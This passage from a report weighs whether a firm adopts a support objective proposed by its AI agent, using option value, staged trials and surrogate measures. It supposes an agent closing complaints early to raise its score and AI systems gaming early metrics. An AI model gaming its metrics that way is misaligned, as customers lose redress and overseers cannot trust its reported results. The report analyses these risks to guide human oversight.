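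Wu also reports that developers could still use GPT-4o, but not as ChatGPT users had last known it. In February 2026 OpenAI removed the developer version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT, and by the time Wu wrote, the company had not released a fixed copy of that version. The newest fixed copy dated from November 2024, and OpenAI had changed the model since then, including in an April 2025 update that it rolled back.

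People could come to rely on the support agent much as they did on GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was a product and not an objective that an AI proposed. Some customers might get used to answers at two in the morning and plan their month-end accounts around them. The firm should tell customers from the start that the faster service is on trial, and budget for a temporary night shift in case that service ends. It should also save the exact version and settings of the agent it uses today, because the model's name alone may not be enough to get the same behaviour back.

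### Following one action from permission to complaint

A firm can set aside money for refunds and still give customers no practical way to claim one. To find gaps like this, Shi and DiFranzo follow a single action through seven stages, which they call an action path. The table applies their path to a wrong billing reply in the invented firm, assuming that the firm now holds billing replies for review. Shi and DiFranzo call the fourth stage a checkpoint, but this report uses "stopping point" to avoid confusion with the scheduled decisions about an objective.

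| Stage | Question | The invented firm's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who allowed the action, and within what limits? | The operations director allowed the agent to draft billing replies. |
| Action | Which step had the consequence? | The system sent the reply. |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the effect? | The ticket log holds the question, the reply and the reviewer's name. |
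| Stopping point | Where could someone still have stopped it? | A reviewer could have rejected the draft. |
| Validation | Who checks it, and with what independent evidence? | The reviewer compares the draft with the customer's account. |
| Recovery | How can the firm repair the effect? | The billing team can issue a refund and a corrected statement. |
| Contestation | How can an affected person get a review? | The customer writes to support, and the agent answers. |

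The path fails at the last stage. Suppose a wrong reply gets past the reviewer and the customer complains. The complaint goes to the agent, which may treat it as a new question and close it within a day, because that raises its score. The billing team has the money for a refund but never hears about the mistake.

To repair the link, the firm could put a ticket number and the billing team's address in every reply, so that complaints reach the team without going through the agent. The customer's accountant, who may find the error but has no account with the firm, should be able to complain the same way. Shi and DiFranzo similarly recommend letting people who never used an agent challenge what it did to them.

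Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. The tools that agents use were clearly visible in 40 of them and records of agents' actions in 37, but only two clearly described recovery and only one a way to contest an action. They chose the documents for their detail, and one person did most of the coding. Companies may also have controls that they don't publish. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how often real systems lack a way to recover, and nobody has yet tested whether using the action path prevents harm. Using it takes the firm perhaps an hour for each type of action, though, which is little enough time to make it worth trying.

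### Irreversible actions and irreversible effects

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear to be irreversible, as when an agent sends an email to a customer. The figure is based on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which Claude classified. A tool call is a single request by an agent to use a tool, for instance to edit a file.

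The figure may be a poor guide to how often a support desk's agent takes irreversible actions. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls and customer service at most a few per cent. Jobs with many repeated file edits also counted more heavily than jobs with few steps. An agent that mostly writes to customers presumably takes irreversible actions much more often. On the other hand, some of the calls that Claude classified may have been tests with no real effect.

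Even when few actions are irreversible, a long job can have a high chance of including one. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992^100) of including at least one irreversible call. The true figure is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain jobs. Anthropic could not check this because it had no reliable way to link calls into sequences.

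But even a perfect count of irreversible actions would understate an objective's permanent effects. Anyone at the firm can reopen a closed ticket, so if the agent closed 100,000 tickets too early, the count would be zero. The firm might still lose hundreds of customers for good. Leaving is the customers' action, often taken months later, so it isn't in the agent's log. The firm therefore has to check its renewals and complaints as well.

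### The inventory for the support firm

The figures below are invented. Suppose the $1.2 million saving comes from moving 20 support staff, who each cost $60,000 a year, to another department. That department will pay them for six months from the start date, 4 January 2027, and then they will leave the company.

| Effect | Kind | Time limit | Cost | Owner | Rehearsed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's target and settings | Restorable exactly | None, if the firm saves the version | Ten minutes' work | Systems manager | Yes |
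| Rewritten help pages | Restorable exactly | None, if the firm keeps the old pages | One hour's work | Help-page editor | Yes |
| Support staff on other work | Restorable at a cost | 4 July 2027 | $46,000 for two weeks' retraining. After the limit, $200,000 and three months to recruit | Head of support | Yes, with three staff |
| Customers who rely on replies at night | Restorable at a cost | None, but reliance grows | $15,000 for a temporary night shift | Head of support | No |
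| Wrong billing advice | Only compensable | Two years, while the firm keeps the log | $150 per customer | Head of billing | Yes, with five old cases |
| Private data taken from a stolen account | Permanent | Before the thief copies the data | No adequate price | Head of security | Yes, locking an account |
| Customers who cancel | Permanent for most | Renewal date | $900 per customer | Operations director | No |

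In the rehearsal, three staff turned out to have lost their access to the ticket system, and restoring it took three days. Without the rehearsal, the head of support would have promised to have the team back in a week.

Given the entry for stolen accounts, the firm should arrange before the objective starts for every report of an unfamiliar login to go straight to a person. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. Under the adoption record, the objective already pauses if the agent closes one such report as a password question, but by then a thief may have the customer's files.

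The operations director can now fill in the blank entry. Until 4 July 2027, restoring the old objective would take two weeks and cost about $61,000, including the night shift. After that date, it would take three months and cost about $215,000. Neither figure includes compensation or the value of lost customers.

The first customers to have spent a full year under the new objective renew in January 2028, six months after the cheaper option for returning to the old objective expires. To keep the 20 staff available until then, the firm would have to pay them itself for another six months. That would cost $600,000, half of the yearly saving.

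## Deciding whether to adopt, run a trial or wait

The operations director now knows what it would cost to go back to the old objective. He can adopt the new objective permanently, adopt it for nearly all customers while staying ready to withdraw it, try it on a small share of them, or wait. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s. They recommend caution or speed depending largely on whether the decision can be reversed and whether going ahead is the only way to get evidence.

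### The value of keeping a choice open

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who doesn't know how much people will value the forest might use an average estimate and build if the road is worth more. Henry proved that planners who do this choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. The average leaves out the benefit of waiting, which lets the planner learn more about the forest's value before deciding whether to destroy it permanently. Economists now call this benefit option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974) reached a similar conclusion in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

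The invented firm can calculate it. Suppose its estimates have changed since it wrote the adoption record. The director now estimates a 30% chance that the new objective adds two percentage points to cancellations from the start, and a 70% chance that it does no harm. The added cancellations would lose the firm 4,000 customers a year. The finance team has lowered the value of a lost customer from $900 to $500, so the harm would cost $2 million a year.

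A harmless objective saves the firm $100,000 a month. A harmful one saves the same amount but costs the firm $167,000 a month in lost customers, for a net loss of about $67,000. The average gain is 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $67,000, or about $50,000 a month, so permanent adoption is worth $1.80 million over three years.

Now suppose that the firm could never go back, but that another company will publish a reliable answer in five months. Let V be the value of adopting for the remaining 31 months, which is $3.1 million if the objective is harmless and −$2.07 million if it is harmful. The option value is

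E[max(0, V)] − max(0, E[V])

The first term is the average result if the firm learns the answer and then decides, 0.7 × $3.1 million = $2.17 million. The second is the result if it decides on the average alone, 31 × $50,000 = $1.55 million. The difference is $620,000, but waiting costs the firm five months of average gains, or $250,000, so on average it gains $370,000 more by waiting than by adopting at once. The general rule, from Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), is to make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

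The firm should pay at most $370,000 for the answer, not $620,000, because without it the firm would adopt at once and expect $1.80 million. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes option value from the value of information in the whole decision.

According to Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, the 1974 papers established that the argument for delay holds when benefits are uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn. Those results also assumed either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. Later economists doubted that the argument held more widely. Narain and colleagues argue that it usually does, and that the genuine exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

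A more serious limitation for the support firm is that the case for delay assumes information will arrive even if the firm does nothing. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that this case can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms. The firm may be in a similar position, since no other company has its customers or its agent.

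### When only use reveals the harm

Economists disagree about how this applies to AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) concludes that society should adopt technologies such as generative AI gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster, while it learns about the risks. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) points out that Acemoglu and Lensman assume people learn over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if harms appear only through use.

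In his model, a planner decides what share of possible users, x₁, will adopt AI in one period and what share will use it in the next. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out in the first period equals x₁. When no harm appears, the planner's estimate of the chance of harm falls from μ to

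μ(1 − x₁) / [μ(1 − x₁) + 1 − μ]

If adoption is reversible, a planner who starts with everyone learns the truth and continues only if AI is harmless. The average result is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight on the second period. This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in that denominator, but the expression above gives a plus.)

For the support firm, b is $1.2 million and d is $2 million. If it can't learn more later, it should adopt when the chance of harm is below 60%. With two one-year periods of equal weight, the limit rises to 75%, because the firm would withdraw after a bad first year and get another year of savings after a good one. A small trial wouldn't help a pessimistic firm. If the firm put the chance of harm at 70% and a trial on fewer than about 36% of customers found no harm, its estimate would still be above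 60% and it wouldn't adopt.

If adoption can't be reversed, the best starting share with the firm's figures and a 50% chance of harm is 75%, compared with 100% if no information were coming. With a 62% chance of harm, it is about 46%, compared with zero without new information. The prospect of learning more therefore lowers the best starting share for an optimistic planner and can raise it for a pessimistic one.

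| Effect of learning on the pace of adoption | Harms appear only through use | Information arrives without use |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Faster | No change |
| Adoption is irreversible, and the planner is optimistic | Slower | Slower |
| Adoption is irreversible, and the planner is pessimistic | Sometimes faster | No change |

The decision depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of discovering harm equals the share of users in the trial. If so, a trial on 5% of customers has only a 5% chance of revealing a harmful objective. The assumption is reasonable for rare harms. At two serious stolen-account cases a year, the firm would have about a 57% chance of seeing at least one case within five months if it used the objective for all customers, and about a 4% chance if it used it for 5% of them.

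But the assumption is too pessimistic for common harms. Five per cent of the firm's customers is 10,000 people, and a two-point rise in cancellations can show up almost as clearly among them as among all 200,000. Gans doesn't reject small trials in practice either, and *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) calls for more small-scale experiments so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage.

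### Three years under each choice

Suppose the support firm can run a test that always gives the right answer after five months. It can test the objective on 5% of customers, or adopt it for 99% and keep 1% as a holdback group. Either way, it will then adopt the objective for everyone if it is harmless and withdraw it if it is harmful. The calculation ignores interest and, for now, the cost of withdrawal.

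By the end of the test, five-twelfths of the customers have had a renewal date. If the objective is harmful, some of them have left because of it. The other seven-twelfths reach their renewal date after the firm withdraws the objective. The better service may persuade them to stay, in which case the withdrawal prevents the losses that the firm hasn't yet seen. Or they may have already decided whether to renew, in which case the firm loses as many customers as it would have lost in a full year.

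| | 5% trial | Wide adoption (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Savings during the five months | $25,000 | $495,000 |
| Savings over three years if harmless | $3.125 million | $3.595 million |
| Cost of lost customers if harmful and withdrawal cancels the unseen harm | $42,000 | $825,000 |
| Cost of lost customers if harmful and the harm lasts | $100,000 | $1.98 million |
| **Average result if withdrawal cancels the unseen harm** | **$2.18 million** | **$2.42 million** |
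| **Average result if the harm lasts** | **$2.17 million** | **$2.07 million** |

For example, if the harm lasts, wide adoption gives $2.07 million (0.7 × $3.595 million + 0.3 × ($0.495 million − $1.98 million)). All four results are higher than the $1.80 million from permanent adoption, because the test lets the firm avoid up to 31 months of losses.

The ranking changes because putting more customers on the new objective during the test raises the average result if withdrawal cancels the unseen harm, but lowers it if the harm lasts. If x is the share of customers on the new objective during the test, the average result in millions of dollars is 2.17 + 0.25x in the first case and 2.17 − 0.10x in the second. With everyone on the objective, five months of savings come to $0.5 million, while the expected harm is $0.25 million in the first case and $0.6 million in the second.

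Wide adoption is therefore better if five months of a harmful objective, applied to everyone, would lose fewer than 3,333 customers in total, whenever they leave. If the harm builds up month by month, as in the firm's earlier estimates, five months would do five-twelfths of a year's damage and lose 1,667 customers. Wide adoption would still be better, even though most of those customers would leave after the firm withdrew the objective.

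The cost of restoring the old objective makes little difference. The firm has a 30% chance of having to spend $61,000 after wide adoption, which lowers the average result by about $18,000. However, a test that starts on 4 January ends in early June, so a delay of more than a month would push the firm past 4 July, when restoring the old objective becomes more expensive.

The director may not know whether the harm would last. Wide adoption has the better average outcome if he puts the chance of lasting harm below about 71%, but he has little basis for an estimate because nobody at the firm has practised winning back customers after poor service. A trial would let the firm practise a withdrawal on 10,000 people before it depends on one for 198,000.

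The calculation also counts only the firm's own losses. If a customer pays a penalty because of wrong billing advice, that loss doesn't appear in the firm's accounts unless the firm pays compensation. Even if withdrawal cancels the unseen harm, the trial becomes the better choice once these uncounted losses average more than $1.25 per customer over the five months. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly find that firms adopt at the wrong pace when they don't bear all the damage they cause. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a sandbox, a restricted setting, and then use what it learns to allow or withdraw the system.

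The 5% trial seems the better start for the support firm. It gives up at most about $235,000 on average compared with wide adoption, but it exposes far fewer people to harms the firm can't adequately remedy, such as stolen accounts. A firm that had already withdrawn similar changes without losing customers could reasonably choose wide adoption.

### If the test can be wrong

No real test is always right. The next table assumes that the test is equally likely to classify harmful and harmless objectives correctly, and that the firm always follows the result.

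| Average result over three years | Always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent adoption, no test | $1.80 million | $1.80 million | $1.80 million |
| 5% trial, harm lasts | $2.17 million | $1.89 million | $1.61 million |
| Wide adoption, harm lasts | $2.07 million | $1.83 million | $1.58 million |
| 5% trial, withdrawal cancels unseen harm | $2.18 million | $1.90 million | $1.62 million |
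| Wide adoption, withdrawal cancels unseen harm | $2.42 million | $2.14 million | $1.86 million |

If the test is right 90% of the time, the order of the options stays the same. At 80%, the trial is worse than permanent adoption, and wide adoption with a test is worthwhile only if withdrawal cancels the unseen harm. The trial beats permanent adoption only if its test is right at least about 87% of the time. A real test's accuracy depends partly on how long it runs.

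False alarms cost more here than missed harms. The firm gives up $3.1 million in later savings if the test wrongly flags a harmless objective, and loses about $2.07 million if the test misses a harmful one. Harmless objectives are also more likely in this example, so each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate costs $21,700 on average, compared with $6,200 for each point added to the missed-harm rate. A director who withdraws the objective at the slightest bad sign could easily lose more than the trial was supposed to save.

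The comparison would reverse for a more dangerous objective. If the harm were a leak of medical records that cost $50 million, missing it would matter far more than losing the savings, and the firm should accept many false alarms. The firm should estimate the cost of a missed harm and of a false alarm before it decides how much evidence to require.

### The costs of waiting

Waiting five months is worth $2.17 million to the support firm, about the same as the 5% trial, if a reliable answer arrives from elsewhere. If no answer arrives and the firm then adopts anyway, waiting is worth only $1.55 million. Anyone who recommends delay should therefore be able to say what information will arrive, from whom and by when. The need to know more is a reason to run a test, but it justifies waiting only if someone is collecting the evidence.

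These sums already include the forgone savings, but they omit two other disadvantages of waiting. Competitors may attract customers with faster replies, and the present objective may be doing harm. The firm judges its agent by customer satisfaction. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, people gave good ratings to a chatbot whose advice they often came to regret. The support agent might likewise be earning high scores for pleasant answers that later turn out to be wrong.

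If such costs exceed about $20,000 for each month that everyone stays on the old objective, wide adoption is better than the 5% trial even when the harm lasts. At $500 per customer, that is 40 customers a month, or 0.02% of the firm's customers. So a fairly small problem with the present objective would change the decision.

The director should look for evidence of harm from the present objective as carefully as he looks for harm from the proposal. He could ask customers who cancel whether they are moving to a competitor and why. He could also have someone check a sample of highly rated answers from three months ago. If the present objective turns out to be harmful, the firm could adopt either the agent's proposal or the stricter rival, which leaves out tickets with repeat contacts.

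A firm can also wait to see how a competitor's experiment turns out. This costs little, but Gans notes that there tend to be too few experiments when others can learn from them without paying. The competitor also may not publish its failures, and its customers may react differently from the firm's own.

### When a small trial teaches nothing

Some effects appear only when the new objective applies to nearly everyone. During a 5% trial, the firm still employs its full support staff, who can help customers when the agent fails. After full adoption, 20 of them will have moved to another department. Effects on reputation also depend on scale. A few complaints among 10,000 customers may attract no attention, while the same rate among 200,000 could fill a review site and put off people who have never contacted support.

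Gans argues that laboratory tests can reveal the direct effects of AI but not how people will adapt once it is in general use. For instance, a new social media algorithm may look harmless at first and change people's behaviour only after wide deployment. A small trial with real customers is more realistic, but it has some of the same weakness.

If the trial can't detect the harm that worries the director, and he adopts the objective afterwards, the delay will have gained him almost nothing. His average result is about $1.56 million, which is $240,000 less than if he had adopted at once. The false reassurance may cost him more than that if he cancels the satisfaction survey or lets the support staff go early because the trial went well.

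The firm can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a small, self-contained group. Suppose 10,000 customers use one product that has its own support team. The firm could apply the new objective to all of them and move that team to other work, with an agreement that it can return. The trial would then show what happens when the agent fails with nobody nearby to help. The comparison would be weaker than one with randomly chosen customers, because users of that product may differ from everyone else. The trial also wouldn't show the effect on the firm's wider reputation.

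When a trial with a small group cannot reveal the effects, the director has to choose between rejecting the objective and adopting it widely while keeping the ability to reverse it. Wide adoption is defensible only if the firm can pay for the worst outcome it considers plausible and keeps the support staff available until that outcome would have had time to appear.

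## Choosing early measurements for a late outcome

A five-month test of the support objective would end before any customer had spent a full contract year under it. The firm would have to judge the objective mostly by surrogates, such as how often customers write in again about the same problem. The test's accuracy would therefore depend largely on which surrogates the firm picked.

### What a surrogate must capture

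Medical researchers face similar delays. A cancer drug may shrink a tumour within weeks, but it can take years to learn whether patients live longer. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition for judging a treatment by such an early sign, or surrogate. Once we know how the surrogate has developed in a patient, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve our prediction of the true outcome.

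If solved problems are a valid surrogate for renewals, two groups of the support firm's customers whose problems the agent solved equally well will renew at the same rate, even if one group was served under the new objective and the other under the old. But if curt replies drive away some customers whose problems the agent did solve, the group under the new objective will renew less often, and the surrogate will not reflect that part of the harm.

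A measurement can fail this condition even if it predicts the outcome well in ordinary records. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug reduced arrhythmias, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves an early measurement (the surrogate) that is associated with a better outcome, yet makes the outcome worse.

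### Estimating the late effect

Several surrogates together usually capture more of an effect than one does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them into a single prediction of the late outcome. They start with past records that contain both the early measurements and the outcome, and use them to estimate

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the late outcome, S is the set of surrogates, and X stands for facts that the treatment can't change, such as the size of a customer's company when the trial starts. The function μ is the surrogate index. It gives the average outcome among past people with the same values of S and X. The next step is to calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment, where nobody knows Y yet. If the experiment assigned people at random, the estimated effect of the treatment is

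τ = (average index with the treatment) − (average index without it)

In the simplest case, each surrogate adds a fixed amount to the prediction, and the estimate becomes

τ = γ₁ΔS₁ + γ₂ΔS₂ + …

ΔS₁ is the difference between the two groups on one surrogate, and γ₁ is how much the outcome changed in the past records when that surrogate changed by one unit.

Suppose the support firm's records show that customers who contacted support again about the same problem were 10 percentage points more likely to cancel, and customers whose problem remained unsolved were 20 points more likely. In the trial, the agent makes it tedious to write back, so the share of customers with a repeat contact falls by 4 points. The share with an unsolved problem rises by 10 points. The estimated increase in cancellations is 0.10 × (−4) + 0.20 × 10, or 1.6 percentage points. If the firm adopted the objective for everyone,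 it would lose 3,200 extra customers a year. At $500 per customer, the loss would be $1.6 million, more than the $1.2 million saving.

The estimate is correct only if the surrogates meet Prentice's condition and the past records are comparable with the trial. Comparability means that the same early measurements lead to the same late outcome in both. It would fail if, for example, an unsolved problem mattered more to customers now than it did two years ago because a competitor had made switching easier.

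Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, whose participants researchers had followed for nine years. The programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over those nine years. The average gain over the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so anyone who expected it to last would have overestimated the effect by more than 80%. A surrogate index built on records from three other California sites estimated the nine-year gain at 6.1 points using the same six quarters, but at only 1.1 points using one quarter.

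The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough because they had the nine-year results. Without data linking the treatment to the late outcome, nobody can test whether the conditions hold. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. A firm running a job-training programme could use such a library, but the library would probably have no entry for an AI agent's new support objective.

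### How a surrogate can get the sign wrong

If the support firm tracked only repeat contacts, it would conclude from the same trial that the objective reduces cancellations, when it actually increases them. Its records might show that customers with a repeat contact were 15 points more likely to cancel, because many of them also had an unsolved problem. The estimated change in cancellations would then be 0.15 × (−4), or −0.6 points.

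Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advert gets more clicks without making anyone more interested, so clicks would overstate its effect on purchases. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce this error.

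*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for spotting such a surrogate in advance. One is whether the treatment might harm the outcome in some way that bypasses the surrogate, as curt replies could in the support firm.

A surrogate may go with a good outcome because something else causes both. Suppose customers whose tickets the agent closed within a day renewed more often. They may have had easy problems, in which case closing hard tickets faster won't increase renewals. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden causes of this kind make estimates of long-term benefits too high, and that a change can raise short-term engagement while reducing long-term retention.

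VanderWeele also asks whether the treatment improves the surrogate for different people than those whose outcome depends on it. Imagine that 180,000 of the firm's customers use its software occasionally and don't much care how fast support is, while 20,000 depend on it daily. Under the new objective, the share of tickets closed within a day rises from 60% to 80% for the occasional users but falls from 60% to 40% for the daily users, because the agent puts off their harder questions. If both groups send tickets at the same rate, the overall share rises from 60% to 76%. But if the delays make 10% of the daily users leave, the firm loses 2,000 customers.

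*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. Better values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, and the treatment must not make the surrogate worse. Among people with the same surrogate value, treated people must also do at least as well as untreated people. Nobody can check this last condition directly until the late outcomes arrive, so before then the firm has to rely on its answers to VanderWeele's questions.

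### Fourteen days against 63 at Netflix

Netflix has tested how often decisions based on early data match those based on later data. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took 200 past tests of the algorithms that personalise what members see. The tests had 1,098 arms (groups of members who received a particular version). For each arm, they used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its daily average over 63 days, then compared the conclusion they drew from that prediction with the one they would have drawn after the full 63 days.

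Zhang and colleagues report that conclusions from the 14-day and 63-day results agreed about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have agreed with the 63-day results about 79% of the time, the share that showed no statistically significant effect. The 95% is also hard to reconcile with another figure in the study. About 86.5% of the 14-day results showed no significant effect, 7.5 points more than at 63 days, so if both shares are right, agreement can't have been higher than 92.5%.

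The figures for launches are more useful. Suppose Netflix launches every change that shows a significant benefit. For every 100 changes with a significant benefit at 63 days, it would have launched 65 based on the 14-day data (a recall of 65%). It would also have launched about 17 changes without a significant benefit at 63 days, though none with significant harm. So 79% of the changes it launched would have had a significant benefit at 63 days (the precision).

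Netflix can tolerate missing 35% of good changes because it has many more to try. Zhang and colleagues calculate that about 53% more tests would make up for the misses, and a two-week cycle leaves room for up to four times as many tests as a two-month one. The calculation assumes that further ideas would be as good as the earlier ones and take almost no resources to test. The support firm has one proposal and perhaps one rival, so if it wrongly rejects a harmless objective, it can't make up for the loss by testing many others. The 65% figure also measures how well the early data detected benefits, whereas the support firm mainly needs to detect harm.

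The study's task was also easier than the firm's because its surrogate was part of the outcome it predicted. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. For the firm, measurements taken in February include no part of the outcome when a customer's contract ends in November.

### Where early and late effects disagree

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a day-long workshop. Most thought that changes seldom have opposite effects in the short and long run, and that published work overstates how often this happens because reversals make interesting papers. Researchers at Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. This strict definition excludes an early gain that later becomes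 a loss too small to be statistically significant.

The experts said reversals are more common in changes to signals of content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and pricing. Aggressive monetisation raises revenue until players leave. In pricing, Airbnb has found that the time between booking and stay can distort short tests. The best-documented cases concern quality and relevance.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
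|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals, including those against clickbait, from one group's feed | After one month, activity was higher on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the holdback group |
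| Facebook sent people only the notifications relevant to them | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |

A 63-day test might well have missed the reversals at Facebook. The agent's proposal also resembles Facebook's removal of quality signals, because it would reward the agent for volume instead of for satisfying customers. Good early results should therefore reassure the support firm less than they would for an ordinary change, such as a new layout for its help pages.

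Even if an early measurement gets the sign of an effect right, the size can later change enough to reverse a decision. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. In an experiment with adverts on the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. The support firm already suspects that its objective will raise cancellations, so it needs to know by how much. At $500 per customer, the objective loses money if cancellations rise by more than 1.2 percentage points. If the firm approves it based on an early estimate of 0.8 points and the effect later doubles to 1.6, the objective will lose money.

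Sigerson and colleagues warn that the evidence behind the experts' view that reversals are rare is limited and selected. Long experiments are expensive, so platforms reserve them for their most important changes. Teams usually stop a test early if it goes very badly, which leaves more evidence about surrogates that predicted a benefit than about surrogates that predicted harm. The experts also came from companies that have millions of users and run thousands of tests a year. Their view is a useful starting estimate for an ordinary product change, but it is weak evidence about objectives that an AI system proposes and then pursues.

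A surrogate index can also give a false sense of certainty. Its margin of error is often narrower than that of the real outcome, because predictions vary less from person to person than actual behavior does. The margin accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the surrogate is wrong. The experts also preferred simple surrogates to elaborate ones, because managers lose trust in a surrogate when nobody can explain why it changed.

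### Why an AI-proposed objective is harder to measure

One of the workshop's experts described how a surrogate can stop working once people optimize for it. A platform finds that users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, so a team sends everyone a notification on the seventh day. More people open the app that day, but the notification hasn't given them a reason to stay, so day-7 activity no longer predicts day-60 activity. Sigerson and colleagues call this metric gaming.

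An AI agent can do the same without anyone planning it, because it tries many ways to raise its score and keeps those that work. The support firm's choice of surrogate therefore depends on which objective it is testing. Repeat contacts are a reasonable surrogate for the agent's own proposal, because that proposal doesn't reward the agent for reducing them. They are a poor surrogate for the stricter rival objective, because it rewards the agent whenever a customer gives up on writing back.

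New objectives also have no past experiments to learn from. The workshop's experts agreed that a surrogate works well only among experiments of the same kind, so a surrogate learned from experiments on notifications may mislead in a test of rankings. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If Prentice's condition and comparability both held, and the relationships were linear, the effects of a change would follow the same trend over time as the ordinary level of the outcome, but the two trends clearly differed (p = 0.000023).

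Hartog and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting a new experiment's late effect from past experiments with similar early effects, using the first 20 days to predict day 55. Their method requires many completed long experiments, and the support firm has none. It could also fail for an objective that games a metric, since the early results might look exactly like those of an honest improvement, and the method would then match the objective with past successes.

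Even a firm with many past tests can overestimate how well a surrogate predicts the late outcome. If one group happens to contain unusually keen users, it will score high both early and late, whatever the change did. Across many tests, these chance differences make the early measure look like a better predictor than it is. One remedy is to split each test's users at random into two halves and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other.

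An adopted objective also stays in force, so measurements the firm takes by the end of March cannot capture a bad answer that the agent will give in September. Prentice's condition therefore fails for almost any permanent change, and the firm should repeat its early measurements throughout the year.

### AI agents that propose rewards at YouTube

Google already lets AI agents propose reward functions for ranking YouTube videos. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which uses Google's Gemini models. One agent proposes changes and screens them on past data. Another chooses the most promising, tests them on live traffic and records the results, which both agents use to decide what to try next.

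To propose a reward, the system first searches user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. It then writes a new reward function and trains a ranking model on it. It checks every model against the same separate measure, such as how well the model's predictions match which videos people watched for a long time, because comparing models by how well each one learns its own reward would always favor easy rewards, such as predicting clicks.

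The support firm should apply the same principle. If the agent closes 85% of tickets within a day under its proposed objective, that shows only that the agent does well on the objective it proposed. The firm has to compare results under both objectives using a measure that neither one targets.

One of the rewards Google launched multiplied the existing formula by a new factor for whether a user is actively engaging with the site. It raised the main metric for YouTube as a whole by 0.05% (95% confidence interval 0.02% to 0.08%) and the metric for the part of the site under test by 0.17% (0.13% to 0.22%). In another case, the system found better settings for an existing reward in two weeks, after engineers had tried for several months without success. People supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

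These results show that AI-proposed rewards can improve live business metrics, but not that the rewards benefit users in the long run. Wang and colleagues say the true feedback arrives over days or weeks, but they don't report how long the live tests lasted. In the earlier YouTube case, three weeks of data gave the wrong sign for watch time. A reward that favours active engagement could have the same problem if it promotes videos that people later regret watching.

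The speed of such a system creates another risk. Wang and colleagues say it runs about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers. If 100 useless changes were tested live at the usual 95% confidence level, two or three would seem beneficial by chance. An agent that screens many rewards on the same early measure will also tend to pick those that exploit the measure's flaws. The more proposals an agent has screened, the more the firm should insist on a fresh test of the winner.

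Other companies give agents less freedom. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a system that improves a search-ranking model while people control the objective, the final review and the live experiment. The system raised search volume by 0.23%. Because the two systems work on different products, their results can't show which division of labour is better. But the search system's gain suggests that a company can benefit from automated research without letting agents write the objective.

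### Evidence that the agent can influence

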